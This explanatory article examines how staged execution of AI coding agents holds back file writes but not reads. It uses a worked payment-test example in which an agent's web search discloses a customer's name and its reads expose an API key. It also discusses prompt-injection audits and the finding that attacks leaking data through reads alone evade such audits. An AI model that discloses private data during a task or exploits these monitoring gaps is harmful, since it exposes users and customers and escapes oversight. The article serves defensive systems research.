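# Information leakage through reads during staged agent execution

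## How staged execution works and what it holds back

Staged execution runs an AI agent on a provisional copy of its working environment. The agent edits files, deletes them and prepares messages as usual, but its changes stay in a separate layer until a person or a program reviews them. Approval (commit) applies the changes to the real environment, while rejection (abort) discards them. The method exists to prevent mistakes that are hard to repair, such as wiping a folder that has no backup, and it does this well. It protects confidentiality much less, because an agent has to read in order to work, and staged systems carry out most reads as soon as the agent requests them, before anyone decides whether to keep the run.

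### Agents, tool calls and sandboxes

An AI agent is a large language model with access to tools. The model only produces text. When it needs to open a file, start a program or fetch a web page, it writes a structured request, called a tool call, and the software around it carries out the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls that software the harness. The harness returns the result to the model, which issues its next tool call, and the cycle can repeat for hundreds of rounds. A run is one agent's work on one task, from the first tool call until someone accepts or discards the changes.

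Coding agents usually run on the user's own machine, with the user's privileges. Some of their tools, such as a file reader, are part of the harness. Agents can also use the shell to start any program on the machine. The harness can inspect the text of a shell command but not what the command does when it runs. An ordinary build command may run a script from an outside library, and that script can open or change any file it has permission to access.

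One safeguard is for the harness to ask the user before each risky command. This works until the user tires of the questions and approves everything. Another is a sandbox, which limits the files a process can touch and, often, the network addresses it can contact. Someone has to set these limits before the run, and tight limits block legitimate work, while loose ones still let the agent ruin a file. Staging moves the decision to the end of the run, when there are actual changes to review. It usually also needs a sandbox to keep the agent from writing outside the provisional layer.

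### The payment-test run

Take a small online shop whose payment test has started to fail. A developer starts a coding agent in the project folder, under staging, and tells it to fix the test. The agent then does the following:

1. It opens a settings file in the project to see how the code connects to the payment provider. The file holds an API key, the password-like string by which the provider recognises the shop's software.
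2. It runs the test and gets an error message. The message contains a customer's name, because somebody once copied a real order into the test data. The agent pastes the whole message into a web search.
3. It downloads a package from a public registry, since the search results suggest that a different library would cure the fault.
4. It edits three files.

The developer opens the diff, the listing of what changed, dislikes the approach and rejects it. Her three files are exactly as they were.

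For staging, only the edits count as writes. Opening the settings file is a local read, which the machine completes by itself. The search and the download are external reads, because the agent has to send a request to an outside party to get the information.

### Where the writes go

AgentFS, a filesystem for agents from the database company Turso, has the simplest mechanism. Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* describes two layers: the developer's real folder, which the agent cannot change, and a delta layer on top of it, stored as a small database. When the agent first writes to an existing file, AgentFS copies the whole file into the delta layer and changes the copy, a technique called copy-on-write. New files go straight into the delta layer. When the agent deletes a file, AgentFS adds a marker, called a "whiteout", that hides the original from the agent without changing it.

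When the agent reads a file, AgentFS looks in the delta layer first and, if it finds nothing there, reads the real file. The agent therefore sees its own edits as if they had already been applied. At the end, the developer can list the differences and apply them by hand or with a script, or discard them by deleting the session's database file.

Turso's *AgentFS with copy-on-write overlay filesystem* reproduces a start-up notice in which only the working directory is copy-on-write. The agent can still write directly to the directory for temporary files and to several locations in the user's home directory, including the agent's own settings and the folder of the package manager npm. If the package in the payment-test run came through npm, a cached copy could stay in the home directory after the developer had deleted the session.

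YoloFS, the system that Zhong and colleagues built, covers the entire filesystem and separates the contents of files from their names. It has three parts:

- The file store is a flat directory of numbered files, which holds the contents of everything the agent has changed or created.
- The override tree, which the operating system's kernel keeps in memory, maps each affected path to a numbered file in the store, to a location in the real filesystem, or to nothing if the agent deleted it.
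- The journal is a list to which the kernel adds a line whenever the override tree changes.

Suppose the payment agent edits its first source file. YoloFS copies the file into the store as number 1, points the path at number 1 in the override tree and adds a "stage" record to the journal. Further writes to that file go directly to number 1 and need no new record. If the agent renames a large file, YoloFS moves an entry in the tree without copying the file. At review, a command-line program replays the journal and shows the net changes, listing which files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed. Commit then puts each path's final contents in place in the real filesystem. Abort resets the tree and empties the store and the journal. The agent cannot commit or abort on its own authority.

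YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed, so that the agent can go back a step. Zhong and colleagues tried this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatter that deleted documentation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of them. In the other 3, it took the damage for a normal part of the job, but the changes were still in staging, where a user could reject them. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made odd changes easier to spot. But the user's ability to reject staged changes did not depend on the agent's judgement, which is the main attraction of staging.

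Other designs handle the commit differently. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes BranchFS, in which several agents can try different solutions on parallel branches. When one branch commits, the system copies its changes into the parent and invalidates the competing branches. *Aegis OS* (2026) can run a check, such as a compiler pass, inside the sandbox and, if the combined edits are incompatible, abort the commit before it changes any real file. For office work, *StagedWorkspace* (2026) shows the reviewer which spreadsheet cells and slides changed, as well as which lines of text.

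### Messages that wait in an outbox

A copy-on-write layer cannot hold back an email, because there is no original underneath to preserve, so the sender has to delay sending it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime of the same name that does this. The runtime puts file changes into shadow state, a view of the project private to the run. It puts each outgoing action into an effect outbox, as an entry that records the destination, the content and any permission still missing.

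A run in Cordon passes through three phases. In the prepare phase the agent works, and its file changes and outgoing actions accumulate. In the validate phase Cordon checks them together, including which earlier results each one derives from. The last phase is commit or abort. Chen and colleagues write a run as a transaction *T* with several fields. *R* lists the things the run read, *W* and *D* its local writes and deletions, and *E* its external effects. Their condition for committing is:

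commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

Cordon may commit a run only if the run satisfies the constraints in force at that time (*C*ₜ, which combines the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy), every external effect is still waiting, and Cordon can still restore the files. Abort restores *W* and *D* and blocks *E*, but it has no operation for *R*. The run's reads can count against it during validation, but nothing in the protocol reverses them.

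Commit handles files and messages separately. Cordon writes a manifest of everything it will do, then moves the approved file changes into the real project as a unit and releases the messages one by one, tracking the state of each. Every entry carries an identifier that guards against sending the same message twice after a crash. Once a message has been sent, Cordon can only record that and support compensation, such as a correction. The guarantee for files is stronger. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds and left no differences. This guarantee holds only for tools whose effects Cordon can observe. When a tool changes something through a channel that Cordon does not support, Cordon either blocks it or records that the run crossed the boundary.

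### Where the reads go

AgentFS, YoloFS and Cordon all give the agent the settings file's real contents. AgentFS finds no changed copy in the delta layer, so it reads the original. Turso states that the agent can read everything. YoloFS's *Design and implementation* explains that YoloFS first checks a permission rule for the path, then serves the staged version or the real one. It can stop a read during that check, typically by asking the user about a path outside the project, but it allows operations inside the project without asking. Cordon lets read-only operations execute immediately. When the agent runs a command, Cordon copies the working tree into a temporary directory and applies the staged edits to the copy. It skips some bulky folders to save time, but it copies ordinary settings files, including the one that contains the key.

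The differences are larger for the web search and the package download. AgentFS's sandbox uses rules about file paths, and Turso describes no control over network traffic. Turso's demonstration starts Claude Code inside the sandbox, and Claude Code needs a connection to its model. Zhong and colleagues limit YoloFS to the filesystem and describe protecting other interfaces as complementary to their work. Under either system, the search, including the customer's name, leaves the machine immediately unless the harness or a separate sandbox stops it.

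Cordon's design has difficulty with network requests, which Chen and colleagues count among the external effects that should wait for commit. Applied strictly, that rule would hold the search query in the outbox until the developer had approved the run. But the agent needs the search results to write the fix that the developer is going to judge. The rule works better for a message to a colleague, which can wait an hour and still serve its purpose.

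The Cordon prototype handles this with an exception. Commands have no network access by default, but if a tool declares that it needs the network, Cordon starts a local proxy and routes the tool's traffic through it. The proxy permits only hosts on an allowlist, and Cordon turns its log into egress records. A download from a permitted package registry therefore happens live, during the prepare phase. For a web-search tool outside the shell, the handling would depend on how the person who connected it to Cordon had classified it. A search would run immediately if the tool was classified as a read, but if it was classified as an effect, the search would wait in the outbox and the agent would have to carry on without an answer.

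| System | Read of the settings file | Search and download | Trace for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFS | Falls through to the real file | Turso describes no network control | The diff lists changes only |
| YoloFS | Passes a permission rule, then reaches the real file | Lies outside the filesystem, so YoloFS does not handle it | Notes on reads that YoloFS refused or put to the user |
| Cordon | Runs at once, on the run's view of the project | Commands need a declaration and go through a live proxy; other tools depend on their classification | Handles for results, and egress records from the proxy |

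### What a reviewer can see of the reads

Before she decides, the developer might want to know what the run has read. The AgentFS diff doesn't show this, because it compares the delta layer with the original folder, and reading a file changes neither.

YoloFS is the more instructive case because its journal can be mistaken for a full history of the session. The journal has stage, delete and rename records for the agent's actions, and markers for snapshots and returns to earlier snapshots. In the earlier version of Zhong and colleagues' paper it held nothing else, so no reads appeared in it. In the later version, the journal also logs changes to the permission rules, and it logs the path and outcome of an access if YoloFS blocked it or asked the user about it. It still doesn't log reads that an existing rule allows. The settings file with the API key is inside the project, where reads need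 no permission, so the developer would review three edited files and find no sign that the agent had opened the settings file.

Zhong and colleagues say they aim to show which files an agent accessed as well as which it changed. The design does this for changes, but for reads it covers only the doubtful cases and leaves out the routine ones, presumably because a build can open thousands of files and a full list would overwhelm the reviewer. Aborting a run in YoloFS also deletes the record of the doubtful reads, because the notes are part of the journal and abort clears the journal. A developer who wants that record has to save it before aborting.

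Cordon keeps a fuller record, though Chen and colleagues give two slightly different accounts of when tool results enter it. In one, every result receives a handle in the transaction's record as soon as the tool returns. In the other, the result of a read-only operation enters the record once a later step builds on it. Either way, an edit based on the settings file would be traceable to that file, and the proxy's records would show which traffic a command had sent out. Cordon also seals an audit record when it aborts, so the evidence can outlast the run. But the query has already reached the search company by the time anyone reads the record.

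### Stale data and secret data

Transactional databases have tracked reads for decades, but they do it to detect stale data, not to prevent information leakage. In optimistic concurrency control, which lets several transactions proceed at once without locking each other out, the system records what each transaction reads in a list called the read set. At commit, the system checks whether anything on the list has changed since it was read. If so, the transaction may have acted on stale data and has to start again.

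Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, apply the idea to agents. In one example, an agent reads that version 17 of a data snapshot's entry shows it has passed validation, and proposes to put the snapshot into service. Before the agent's change takes effect, somebody else updates the entry to version 18. The update may record that validation has now failed, in which case the system should block the agent, or it may be a harmless note for auditors. Zheng and colleagues compared several checks on 1,600 harmless changes per check. A check for any change anywhere in the system blocked all the proposals, a check on the version of the item the agent had read blocked 80%, and a check that tested the relevant facts directly blocked none. The last check covered only the facts on its list, and it missed all five additional hazards outside that list.

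They also found that the check let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions when it took the version number from the model's own proposal, and in none when it used the number that the surrounding software had recorded at the time of the read. The software that serves reads should therefore also write any log of them, since a model's account of what it saw can be wrong.

A read set still doesn't track secrecy, because it lists items and their versions but not the parties that learned something when the agent fetched them. If nobody changes the settings file while the payment agent is working, the check passes, even though the agent now has a working API key in its context. The check would flag a problem if a colleague replaced the key during that time, but only because the agent had worked from an old value.

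The word "isolation" causes a similar confusion. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) adapts the four classical database guarantees to agents, and it uses "isolation" to mean that concurrent runs do not interfere with one another harmfully. Its system cleans up after a failure more thoroughly than most. It excludes the failed attempt's file changes and also keeps the attempt's intermediate context out of the agent's memory, so that a mistaken conclusion does not spoil the next try. This protects later work from errors but is not meant to keep information from outsiders. A search company that received the customer's name during the failed attempt still has its copy.

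## What counts as a read, and what each kind discloses

Sorting an agent's tool calls for staging means determining whether each call changes any state and whether it discloses information to anyone. A call can do either without the other.

| Tool call | Changes state? | Tells an outside party anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the settings file | No | Not by itself |
| Editing a source file under staging | Yes, in the provisional layer | No |
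| Searching the web for the error message | No | Yes, the search company receives the customer's name |
| Emailing a customer about the fault | Yes | Yes |

Staging considers only the middle column, although the search gives an outsider the same name that an email might. In *Ghost Tool Calls*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) therefore label local and external reads separately. They point out that a tool with read-only permission can still disclose information, because the permission limits only what the tool may change.

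### Definitions that stop at state changes

The best-known definition of a harmless read comes from the web. Every web request has a method, such as GET for fetching a page or POST for submitting a form. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard for these methods, defines a method as "safe" if the client neither requests nor expects a change of state on the server. It lists GET as safe, but not POST.

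Most servers add each request to an access log, and a click on an advertisement may charge the advertiser's account. Fielding counts both requests as safe because the client did not ask for those effects. The category exists so that browsers that fetch pages in advance and search-engine crawlers can send requests automatically without risking harm. Harm here means a change or a burden at the server's end, and the definition does not cover what the server learns about the client.

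Fielding discusses two privacy problems elsewhere in the standard. A form that uses GET puts the user's entries into the web address, which may be the wrong place for sensitive data. The Referer header, which tells a server where the client found the link, can reveal the address of a confidential page behind a firewall. Both problems can arise with a request that the standard defines as safe.

In *The HTTP QUERY Method*, Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026) define a newer safe method that carries a body, for queries too long to fit in a web address. They note that it can suit sensitive queries because servers and intermediaries are more likely to log addresses than bodies. But the receiving server still gets the whole query, and software may resend it automatically after a failed connection. A sandbox rule that permitted only safe methods would let an agent send a long document to an outside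 server, as long as the agent didn't ask the server to change anything.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, lets tool authors attach similar labels as hints about how a tool behaves. Its *Class ToolAnnotations* defines a read-only tool as one that does not create, update or delete data in any system. Taken literally, that would exclude any online search whose provider keeps a log. Tool authors presumably interpret the definition the way web developers interpret "safe", and mark a search as read-only.

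The open-world hint is more relevant to disclosure. It is true for tools that deal with an unpredictable set of outside parties, such as web search, and false for tools with a closed domain, such as access to memory. But a lookup at one fixed company could count as closed, even though the company receives every request. Model Context Protocol (2026) also explains the hint largely as a warning about what a tool's output might contain, such as text from an attacker. In its examples, the client skips the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool and examines the output of an open-world tool more closely. A web search is both read-only and open-world, so the client could run it without confirmation and examine the output only after sending the query.

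Model Context Protocol also mentions a stricter rule that blocks open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. To apply it, a client must be able to identify the tools that read private data, but none of the four existing behaviour hints records this. Several open proposals would add a label for it. Even then, a hint would only be a claim by the tool's author, and Model Context Protocol leaves firm guarantees to network controls and sandboxes.

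### What flows in and what flows out

Opening the settings file brings information into the run, in this case the API key. A web search moves information both ways, since the query goes out and the results come in. What comes in determines what the run can leak later. It can also include a prompt injection, which is text that somebody has planted in a page or message and that the model treats as an instruction. Anything that goes out has been disclosed, even if the results are useless.

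In *Ghost Tool Calls*, Mohammadi and colleagues distinguish three routes by which a call discloses information:

- The arguments are the content of the request. In the payment-test run, they include the error message with the customer's name.
- The destination is the service, server or document collection that the agent contacts. A search in a collection on cancer treatment or immigration suggests what the user is dealing with, even if the query is empty.
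- The metadata covers the circumstances of the call, such as its size and timing, the order of several calls and the number of retries.

Different observers see different parts of a read. The search company receives the arguments and can record the metadata. If the request is encrypted, a network operator can see the destination, timing and sizes, but not the arguments. Another customer of the same service may notice a longer queue or an answer already in a shared cache, but sees none of the text.

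Taking the customer's name out of the query would therefore fix only part of the problem. The package download still reveals to the registry which library the shop is trying out. A network operator who sees a search and then a download from the registry can guess that somebody at the shop is looking for new software, without reading either request.

### Why an external read cannot wait in the outbox

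*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts the effects of tool calls by whether a runtime can delay them. Bufferable effects, such as writes to local files, can wait until commit. Externalized effects, such as calls to a remote service, happen as soon as the agent makes the call.

A separate scale describes whether the runtime can undo an effect. A file edit is reversible. A purchase that can be refunded for a fee is reversible with some loss, and so is a call that uses up part of a service's quota. An email or a bank transfer is irreversible, so Mohammadi and colleagues' runtime, Atomix, is meant to hold it until, for example, a person approves it.

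A write can usually be delayed because the agent needs little back from it. But an outbox like Cordon's does not suit external reads such as web searches, because the agent needs the answer before its next step and only the outside party has it.

*Atomix* gives the example of a travel booking in which three branches of a run try different itineraries in parallel. One may find a cheaper rate while another goes over budget, and only one booking should be kept. Mohammadi and colleagues note that the calls have to execute because the agent cannot assess prices and availability without them. Atomix then keeps the winning branch and tries to cancel the other reservations. Cancellation may fail, and even when it works, the travel companies still know where and when the customer was thinking of going.

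On Atomix's own scales, that disclosure would be externalized and irreversible, and the remedy for irreversible effects is approval in advance. A user could approve every price check before it left the machine, but an agent makes far more lookups than purchases, so the user would tire of approving them even sooner than of approving risky commands. It is more practical to change the lookup itself, for instance by answering it from a local copy. A local mirror of a package registry turns a download into a local read, provided someone filled the mirror beforehand.

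### The case for letting local reads through

If only external reads disclose anything, it seems sensible to check those strictly and let the agent read local data freely. Shavit (2026) makes a strong case for this, supported by measurements, in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*.

Shavit's system is a defence against prompt injection. Before the agent reads anything, a language model receives the user's request and the list of available tools, and writes a plan of the tool calls the task should need. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan and flags any that do not fit. With all checks switched on, however, the system falsely flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks, and many of the flagged calls were simple lookups.

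To reduce these, Shavit sorted the 69 tools in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks, by hand:

- 44 are local reads, which look up the user's own mail, calendar, files, chats, travel or banking data.
- 1 is an external read, a tool that fetches web pages, because the address it requests can carry data out.
- 24 are writes or outward actions.

Shavit then exempted the local reads from the audit. An attacker who tricks an agent into opening a confidential email gains nothing until the agent writes or sends something, and the audit still covers those calls.

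Shavit used recorded runs to test letting local reads skip the audit. With all other checks in place, attacks would have succeeded at their harmful step in 2.0% of attacked runs, with or without the exemption. The exemption cut the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call from 31.1% to 23.2%. Exempting the web-page tool as well raised attack success to 5.8%, which is good evidence for treating external reads differently from local ones.

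It is weaker evidence that local reads are harmless. Shavit defines the harmful step as the first malicious call that is not a local read. Exempting local reads leaves the checks on every other call in place, so this figure had little room to change. If the first malicious call of any kind is counted instead, the exemption raised attack success from 3.3% to 11.4%. Shavit explains that many attacks begin with a read such as an email search, and that the audit still catches the later, damaging step. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that reading does no harm. Shavit lists that assumption among the paper's limitations and concedes that an attack that leaked data through reads alone would evade the audit.

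The recordings also come from a May 2024 GPT-4o model. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the agent followed the planted instruction in none of 20 runs, so Shavit's percentages describe older and more susceptible agents.

In the payment-test run, however, the agent put a customer's name into a search without any attack, and any sensible plan for the task would have allowed that search. About 61% of the steps in Shavit's plans set no limits on a call's arguments, so an audit of this kind could easily have let the query through.

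### Four exits that are easy to miss

The argument for allowing local reads freely depends on checking every way data can leave the run. Model Context Protocol makes a related point about an email search tool, whose risk depends on the other tools in the session. Web requests and outgoing messages are obvious exits, but a run usually has others missing from its tool list.

The most immediate is the connection to the model provider. Unless the model runs on hardware that the user controls, the harness sends tool results to the company that hosts it, because the model needs them to choose its next call. When the payment agent opens the settings file, the API key leaves the machine with the next model request, before any search or download. Many users accept this because they have a contract with the provider and trust it about as much as their email host. But they should make that choice deliberately,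 and the label "local read" makes the disclosure easy to overlook. In *Ghost Tool Calls*, Mohammadi and colleagues trust the planning model and leave control over the model provider to future work. An optional part of Shavit's audit also sends data to a hosted model, which reviews flagged calls and receives the arguments of the run's earlier calls, but not their results.

Logging creates further copies of the data. A harness may record each call with its result, and a company may forward those records to an outside monitoring service. A speculative call is one the runtime issues before it knows whether the agent will need it. Mohammadi and colleagues require that no raw arguments from such a call reach a log, cache, retry queue or monitoring tool before the policy check. This requirement is in tension with the wish for a full record of what a run has read. A log that names the settings file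 but omits its contents would give a reviewer most of what she needs without storing the key a second time.

Some agents also keep notes between runs. If the notes are stored outside the provisional layer, as the agent's settings folder is under AgentFS, a line that contains the key can survive an abort. A later run may read the note and copy the key into a request. A check that covers one run at a time will not flag the read, because agents normally read their own notes. Sun and colleagues' system keeps the context of a failed attempt out of memory, which helps only when a run is discarded.

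Of the ways data can leak, only the committed diff requires the developer's approval. If the agent copies the key into a test file and she approves the diff, the key becomes part of the project, and the next upload to a public code repository publishes it. She sees the diff first, but she reads it mainly to judge whether the fix works and can easily miss one long string among hundreds of changed lines. Rejecting the run prevents publication, but it doesn't protect the data from a reviewer who should not have seen it, such as a contractor reviewing the work of an agent with wider access than her own.

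Shavit's premise therefore holds when a run's model, logs and memory all stay inside the trusted boundary and somebody checks its diff for secrets. A typical coding agent with a hosted model does not meet those conditions, because it sends what it reads locally to an outside company within seconds. Whether that is harmless depends on how much the user trusts the company.

### Hard cases

A tool's name does not reliably indicate whether its reads are local. Shavit's classification applies to one benchmark, where tools that read travel data count as local. In a live system, checking a hotel's price would send the city and dates to a booking company, so the same kind of tool's reads would count as external.

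A name lookup is easy to misjudge because programs make it automatically. Before a program can contact a server by name, it has to translate the name into a numerical address, usually through the Domain Name System (DNS). If the machine has no stored answer, it sends the name to a resolver, which the internet provider often runs, and the resolver may forward it to a server that the name's owner controls. The lookup is then an external read, and its argument is the name itself. It discloses the name even if a firewall refuses the connection that follows, so checking only connections is too late to prevent the disclosure.

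A build that downloads dependencies mixes several kinds of call in one command. It reads source files locally and writes compiled files, which staging can hold back. It also requests missing libraries from a registry, disclosing their names and versions to it. If the build tool looks for a company's private packages in a public registry, the package names may reveal an unannounced product.

A build that downloads libraries on its first run may send nothing on the second, because the libraries are already in a local cache. A fixed label for the command cannot capture that difference. The cautious choice is to treat every build as an external read unless it runs without a network connection, since its scripts can contact servers that the developer did not expect and the harness does not account for.

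A query to a shared internal database never leaves the company, but colleagues can still observe it. Model Context Protocol notes the same ambiguity in its open-world hint, where "external" might mean outside the corporate network or outside the local machine. If the payment agent queries the shop's order database and the administrator can already read every order, the query discloses very little.

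Suppose instead that a personnel manager's agent looks up one employee in the medical-leave records. Even a database administrator with permission to read every record can learn from the query log that the manager is interested in this employee now. Without the text of the query, the choice of the medical-leave records still reveals the subject. The query is an external read for this run, although it would be a local one for a user with nothing to hide from the administrator. Whoever configures the agent has to find out both where the database runs and who can read its logs to classify the query correctly.

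## Why discarding a run does not take back what it disclosed

When the developer rejects the payment-test run, the staging system restores her three files, but the search company still has the customer's name. A better staging system would not change this. The argument rests on three premises:

- An outside party that receives a request keeps its own record of it.
- That record lies outside the commit boundary, the line around the files and messages that commit and abort control.
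- Abort acts only inside the commit boundary.

If all three hold, the record is the same after an abort as it was before.

The claim about record-keeping is the least certain, because it depends on how other people run their services. Web servers usually log requests, but a service could answer a query without keeping a record. Even then, the query may already have had an effect, for instance if the company's software used it to choose an advertisement.

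Where the commit boundary falls depends on who controls which machine. The developer's staging system controls a layer on her own disk, but not the search company's servers. When AgentFS, YoloFS and Cordon abort a run, none of the steps they take changes anything on another company's computer.

A system can undo a write by restoring the old version of the file, which it has kept. If the run also sent queries to a search company, discarding the run doesn't erase what the company learned from them, and nobody can make the company forget it.

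### Issued and committed traces

In *Ghost Tool Calls*, Mohammadi and colleagues give a formal model of this kind of disclosure. They built it for runtimes that issue speculative calls to save time and abandon the ones that the agent turns out not to use. The model has four parts:

- The issued trace *S* is the ordered log of every tool call that the runtime sent.
- The committed trace *C* is the part of *S* whose results or side effects the runtime ended up using, in the same order.
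- The view *O*ᵢ(*S*) is whatever observer *i* can recover from *S*.
- The marginal exposure Δᵢ is what observer *i* saw only because of the extra calls.

Δᵢ = *O*ᵢ(*S*) ∖ *O*ᵢ(*C*)

The backslash means "without". *O*ᵢ(*C*) describes a hypothetical run in which the runtime issued only the calls in *C* from the start. Deleting the abandoned calls from the observer's log would not give the same result, because those calls also affect their surroundings. An abandoned search can fill a cache, use up part of a quota or shift the time of a later call. An early call that the agent does use can also add to the exposure, because a provider that logs times sees the call earlier than it otherwise would have. If the provider logs only the text of requests, its record is the same either way.

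Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about the penalty for breaking a lease early. Within a quarter of a second, the runtime searches for tenants' rights, searches for nearby apartments and asks another service for personal-loan rates. The agent answers from the first search alone. *S* contains three calls and *C* contains one, so Δ for the providers together is the apartment search and the loan request. An adversary with both providers' records could conclude from those two calls that the user is looking for a new home and pricing a loan, neither of which the user mentioned. The search company alone would learn about the apartments, and the loan service would learn only that someone was asking about rates.

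A count of extra calls is a poor measure of how much they reveal, since ten abandoned weather searches may matter less than one search about loans. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore also define an inference advantage, which measures how much more likely an adversary is to work out a sensitive fact from *O*ᵢ(*S*) than from *O*ᵢ(*C*).

### Two propositions and their assumptions

Mohammadi and colleagues call their first proposition "no commit-time erasure". It assumes that an observer keeps its observations outside the runtime's commit boundary. If issuing a call revealed anything to that observer and the call was later abandoned, no policy that runs only after commitment can remove that information from what the observer has seen.

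The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption. The proposition is useful mainly because it establishes when a control has to act. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that a runtime can protect an externally observable speculative call only when issuing it, before the call leaves.

The assumption fails for some records, such as the notes on doubtful reads in YoloFS's journal. These notes are inside the commit boundary, so an abort discards them, and someone who first opens the journal afterwards learns nothing about those reads. But anyone who watched the journal during the run has already seen the notes.

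The other proposition is that "read-only is not observation-free". A single revealing search is enough to prove this, because the claim is only that reads can disclose something, not that every read does.

The proposition applies to designs such as Speculative Interaction Agents, which speculates only with read-only tools. This restriction prevents unwanted bookings but not unwanted searches. When Mohammadi and colleagues tested the restriction, an adversary could infer users' intentions about as well as without it.

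### Exposure in the payment-test run

Mohammadi and colleagues study abandoned branches within a run, not whole runs that a person rejects. Applying their model to a rejected run requires a small inference from their definitions.

If the developer approves the run and the agent used every result, then *C* equals *S*, and Δᵢ is empty for every observer. If she rejects the run, *C* is empty, so Δᵢ = *O*ᵢ(*S*) and everything the observers received counts as exposure. An intermediate case occurs when she approves a fix for which the agent used the search results but not the package it had downloaded.

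| Observer | Δᵢ if she rejects the run | Δᵢ if she approves it but the agent never used the package |
|---|---|---|
| Search company | The error message with the customer's name, plus the time and size of the query | Nothing |
| Package registry | The package's name and version, and the time of the download | The same |
| Network operator | Both destinations, with times and sizes | The entries for the registry |
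| Model provider | The settings file with the API key, the error message and the other tool results | The results of the download |

The table leaves out small timing shifts. The row for the model provider is a further extension because Mohammadi and colleagues trust the model. They do acknowledge that a remote provider can see the user's input and the candidate branches before any privacy check runs.

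Δᵢ measures what the discarded work added to an observer's view, so it is the right figure for judging the extra disclosure caused by speculation. Information may still have leaked when Δᵢ is empty, because the search company has the customer's name whether the developer approves or rejects the run. If she is worried about the name, she needs to look at *O*ᵢ(*S*), which her decision does not change.

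Staging also makes it easy to reject a run and try again. Suppose she rejects two attempts and approves the third. *S* then contains the calls of all three runs, while *C* contains only those of the last. If each run worded its search for the error differently and tried a different library, the registry has a list of three libraries that the shop considered. The repeated searches may disclose little more, since the third would have disclosed the same customer's name anyway. Systems that run several attempts in parallel and keep one, as BranchFS does, create the same kind of exposure in less time.

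### Older systems that hold back output

Designers of fault-tolerant systems had to deal with effects they could not undo long before AI agents existed. In rollback recovery, a group of computers saves its state from time to time, returns to a saved state after a crash and continues from there. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) divides the methods into those that rely on saved states alone and those that also log unpredictable events so that the computers can replay them.

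With either family, the system can restore only its own machines. If a computation prints a line and then crashes, it may take a different path after recovery, but the line stays printed. Researchers call this the output-commit problem. The usual solution is to delay output to the outside world until the system can guarantee that it will never roll back the state that produced it.

The database researcher Jim Gray used the term "real actions" for steps that nobody can undo, such as a cash machine paying out notes. A transaction system can postpone them until the transaction commits. Similarly, Speculator, a 2005 extension to the Linux kernel, let a program continue with the predicted result of a slow file operation, but held back any output that depended on the prediction until the real result arrived.

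Cordon's outbox follows this tradition. A web search is also output in this sense, since the query goes to a party that cannot roll back, but the guarantee is harder to get. In rollback recovery, the system can provide the guarantee on its own by writing enough information to disk to reproduce its state after a crash. Speculator only had to wait for a file server. In staging, the guarantee would be the developer's approval, which comes only after the agent has used the search results.

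The older systems also had a different purpose, which was to keep the outside world from seeing output that the system might later contradict. Once the state behind the output was safe, they would let the printer print anything, including a password.

### What a processor leaves behind when it undoes a guess

A closer parallel comes from hardware, where the aim is secrecy. A processor often needs a value from memory to determine which instructions come next. Instead of waiting for the value, it predicts the path, runs the instructions along it and keeps the results provisional. If the prediction was right, it commits the results. If not, it reverts them and takes the correct path. *FSLH* (Blanco, Ducruet and colleagues, 2025) explains that this rollback does not undo changes to the cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. The cache does not affect a program's results, but it does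 affect how long the program takes, which an attacker can measure.

Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in 2018, exploits this gap. In the classic case, a program checks that a position lies within a list before reading from it. The processor wrongly predicts that the check will succeed and reads a secret stored past the end of the list. The program then uses the secret to choose a position in a second list, and the processor loads that part of the second list into the cache. When the check fails, the processor discards both values, but the cached part remains. Since its position depends on the secret, an attacker can recover the secret by timing later reads.

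The payment-test run has a similar structure. The agent reads something sensitive (the error message with the customer's name) and then makes a request that depends on it. Rolling back the run's results does not remove the trace of that request. The agent's trace is much easier to exploit, because the search company receives the name in plain text and needs no measurements.

Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics*, define a security condition that resembles an empty Δᵢ. Their observer sees which memory locations a program uses and which path it takes. The program passes if all starting states that look the same to the observer without speculation also look the same with it. As in the trace model, the baseline is a run without guesses, so whatever the intended run reveals does not count as a violation.

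Processor makers often don't document how their predictors work. Fabian and colleagues get around this by assuming a predictor that is always wrong, and they show that a program that is safe under that assumption is also safe under a large class of other predictors. A designer of staged agents could similarly assume that the developer will reject every run. The designer would then count each external read in full as exposure when the agent requests it, without having to predict the developer's decision.

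Defences against Spectre interrupt it at different steps. In speculative load hardening, the compiler adds code to a program to track whether the processor is on a wrong path. If it is, the code either replaces the position to be read with a harmless one or erases the value after the read. The overhead depends heavily on knowing which data is secret. Blanco and colleagues cite typical overheads of under 1% for cryptographic code, whose programmers have marked the secret inputs, and about 150% for a version that protects any program by treating all data as secret. Their own variant also protects ordinary programs, but masks only the operations that a secret might influence.

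Speculative taint tracking, a hardware design from 2019, lets the processor load a secret on a guessed path and compute with it, but marks every value derived from the secret. If an instruction could reveal a marked value, for example by using it to choose a memory location, the processor delays that instruction until it has confirmed the guess. If the guess was wrong, the instruction never runs, so it leaves no trace in the cache.

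Under the same policy, an agent could read the settings file freely but would have to wait before sending a request that contained anything derived from it. The wait is a problem because a developer may take an hour to approve a run and wants to see finished work, whereas a processor confirms most guesses in a tiny fraction of a second. The policy is therefore practical mainly for requests that do not depend on the secret, which can go out at once, and for the few dependent requests that somebody is willing to approve individually.

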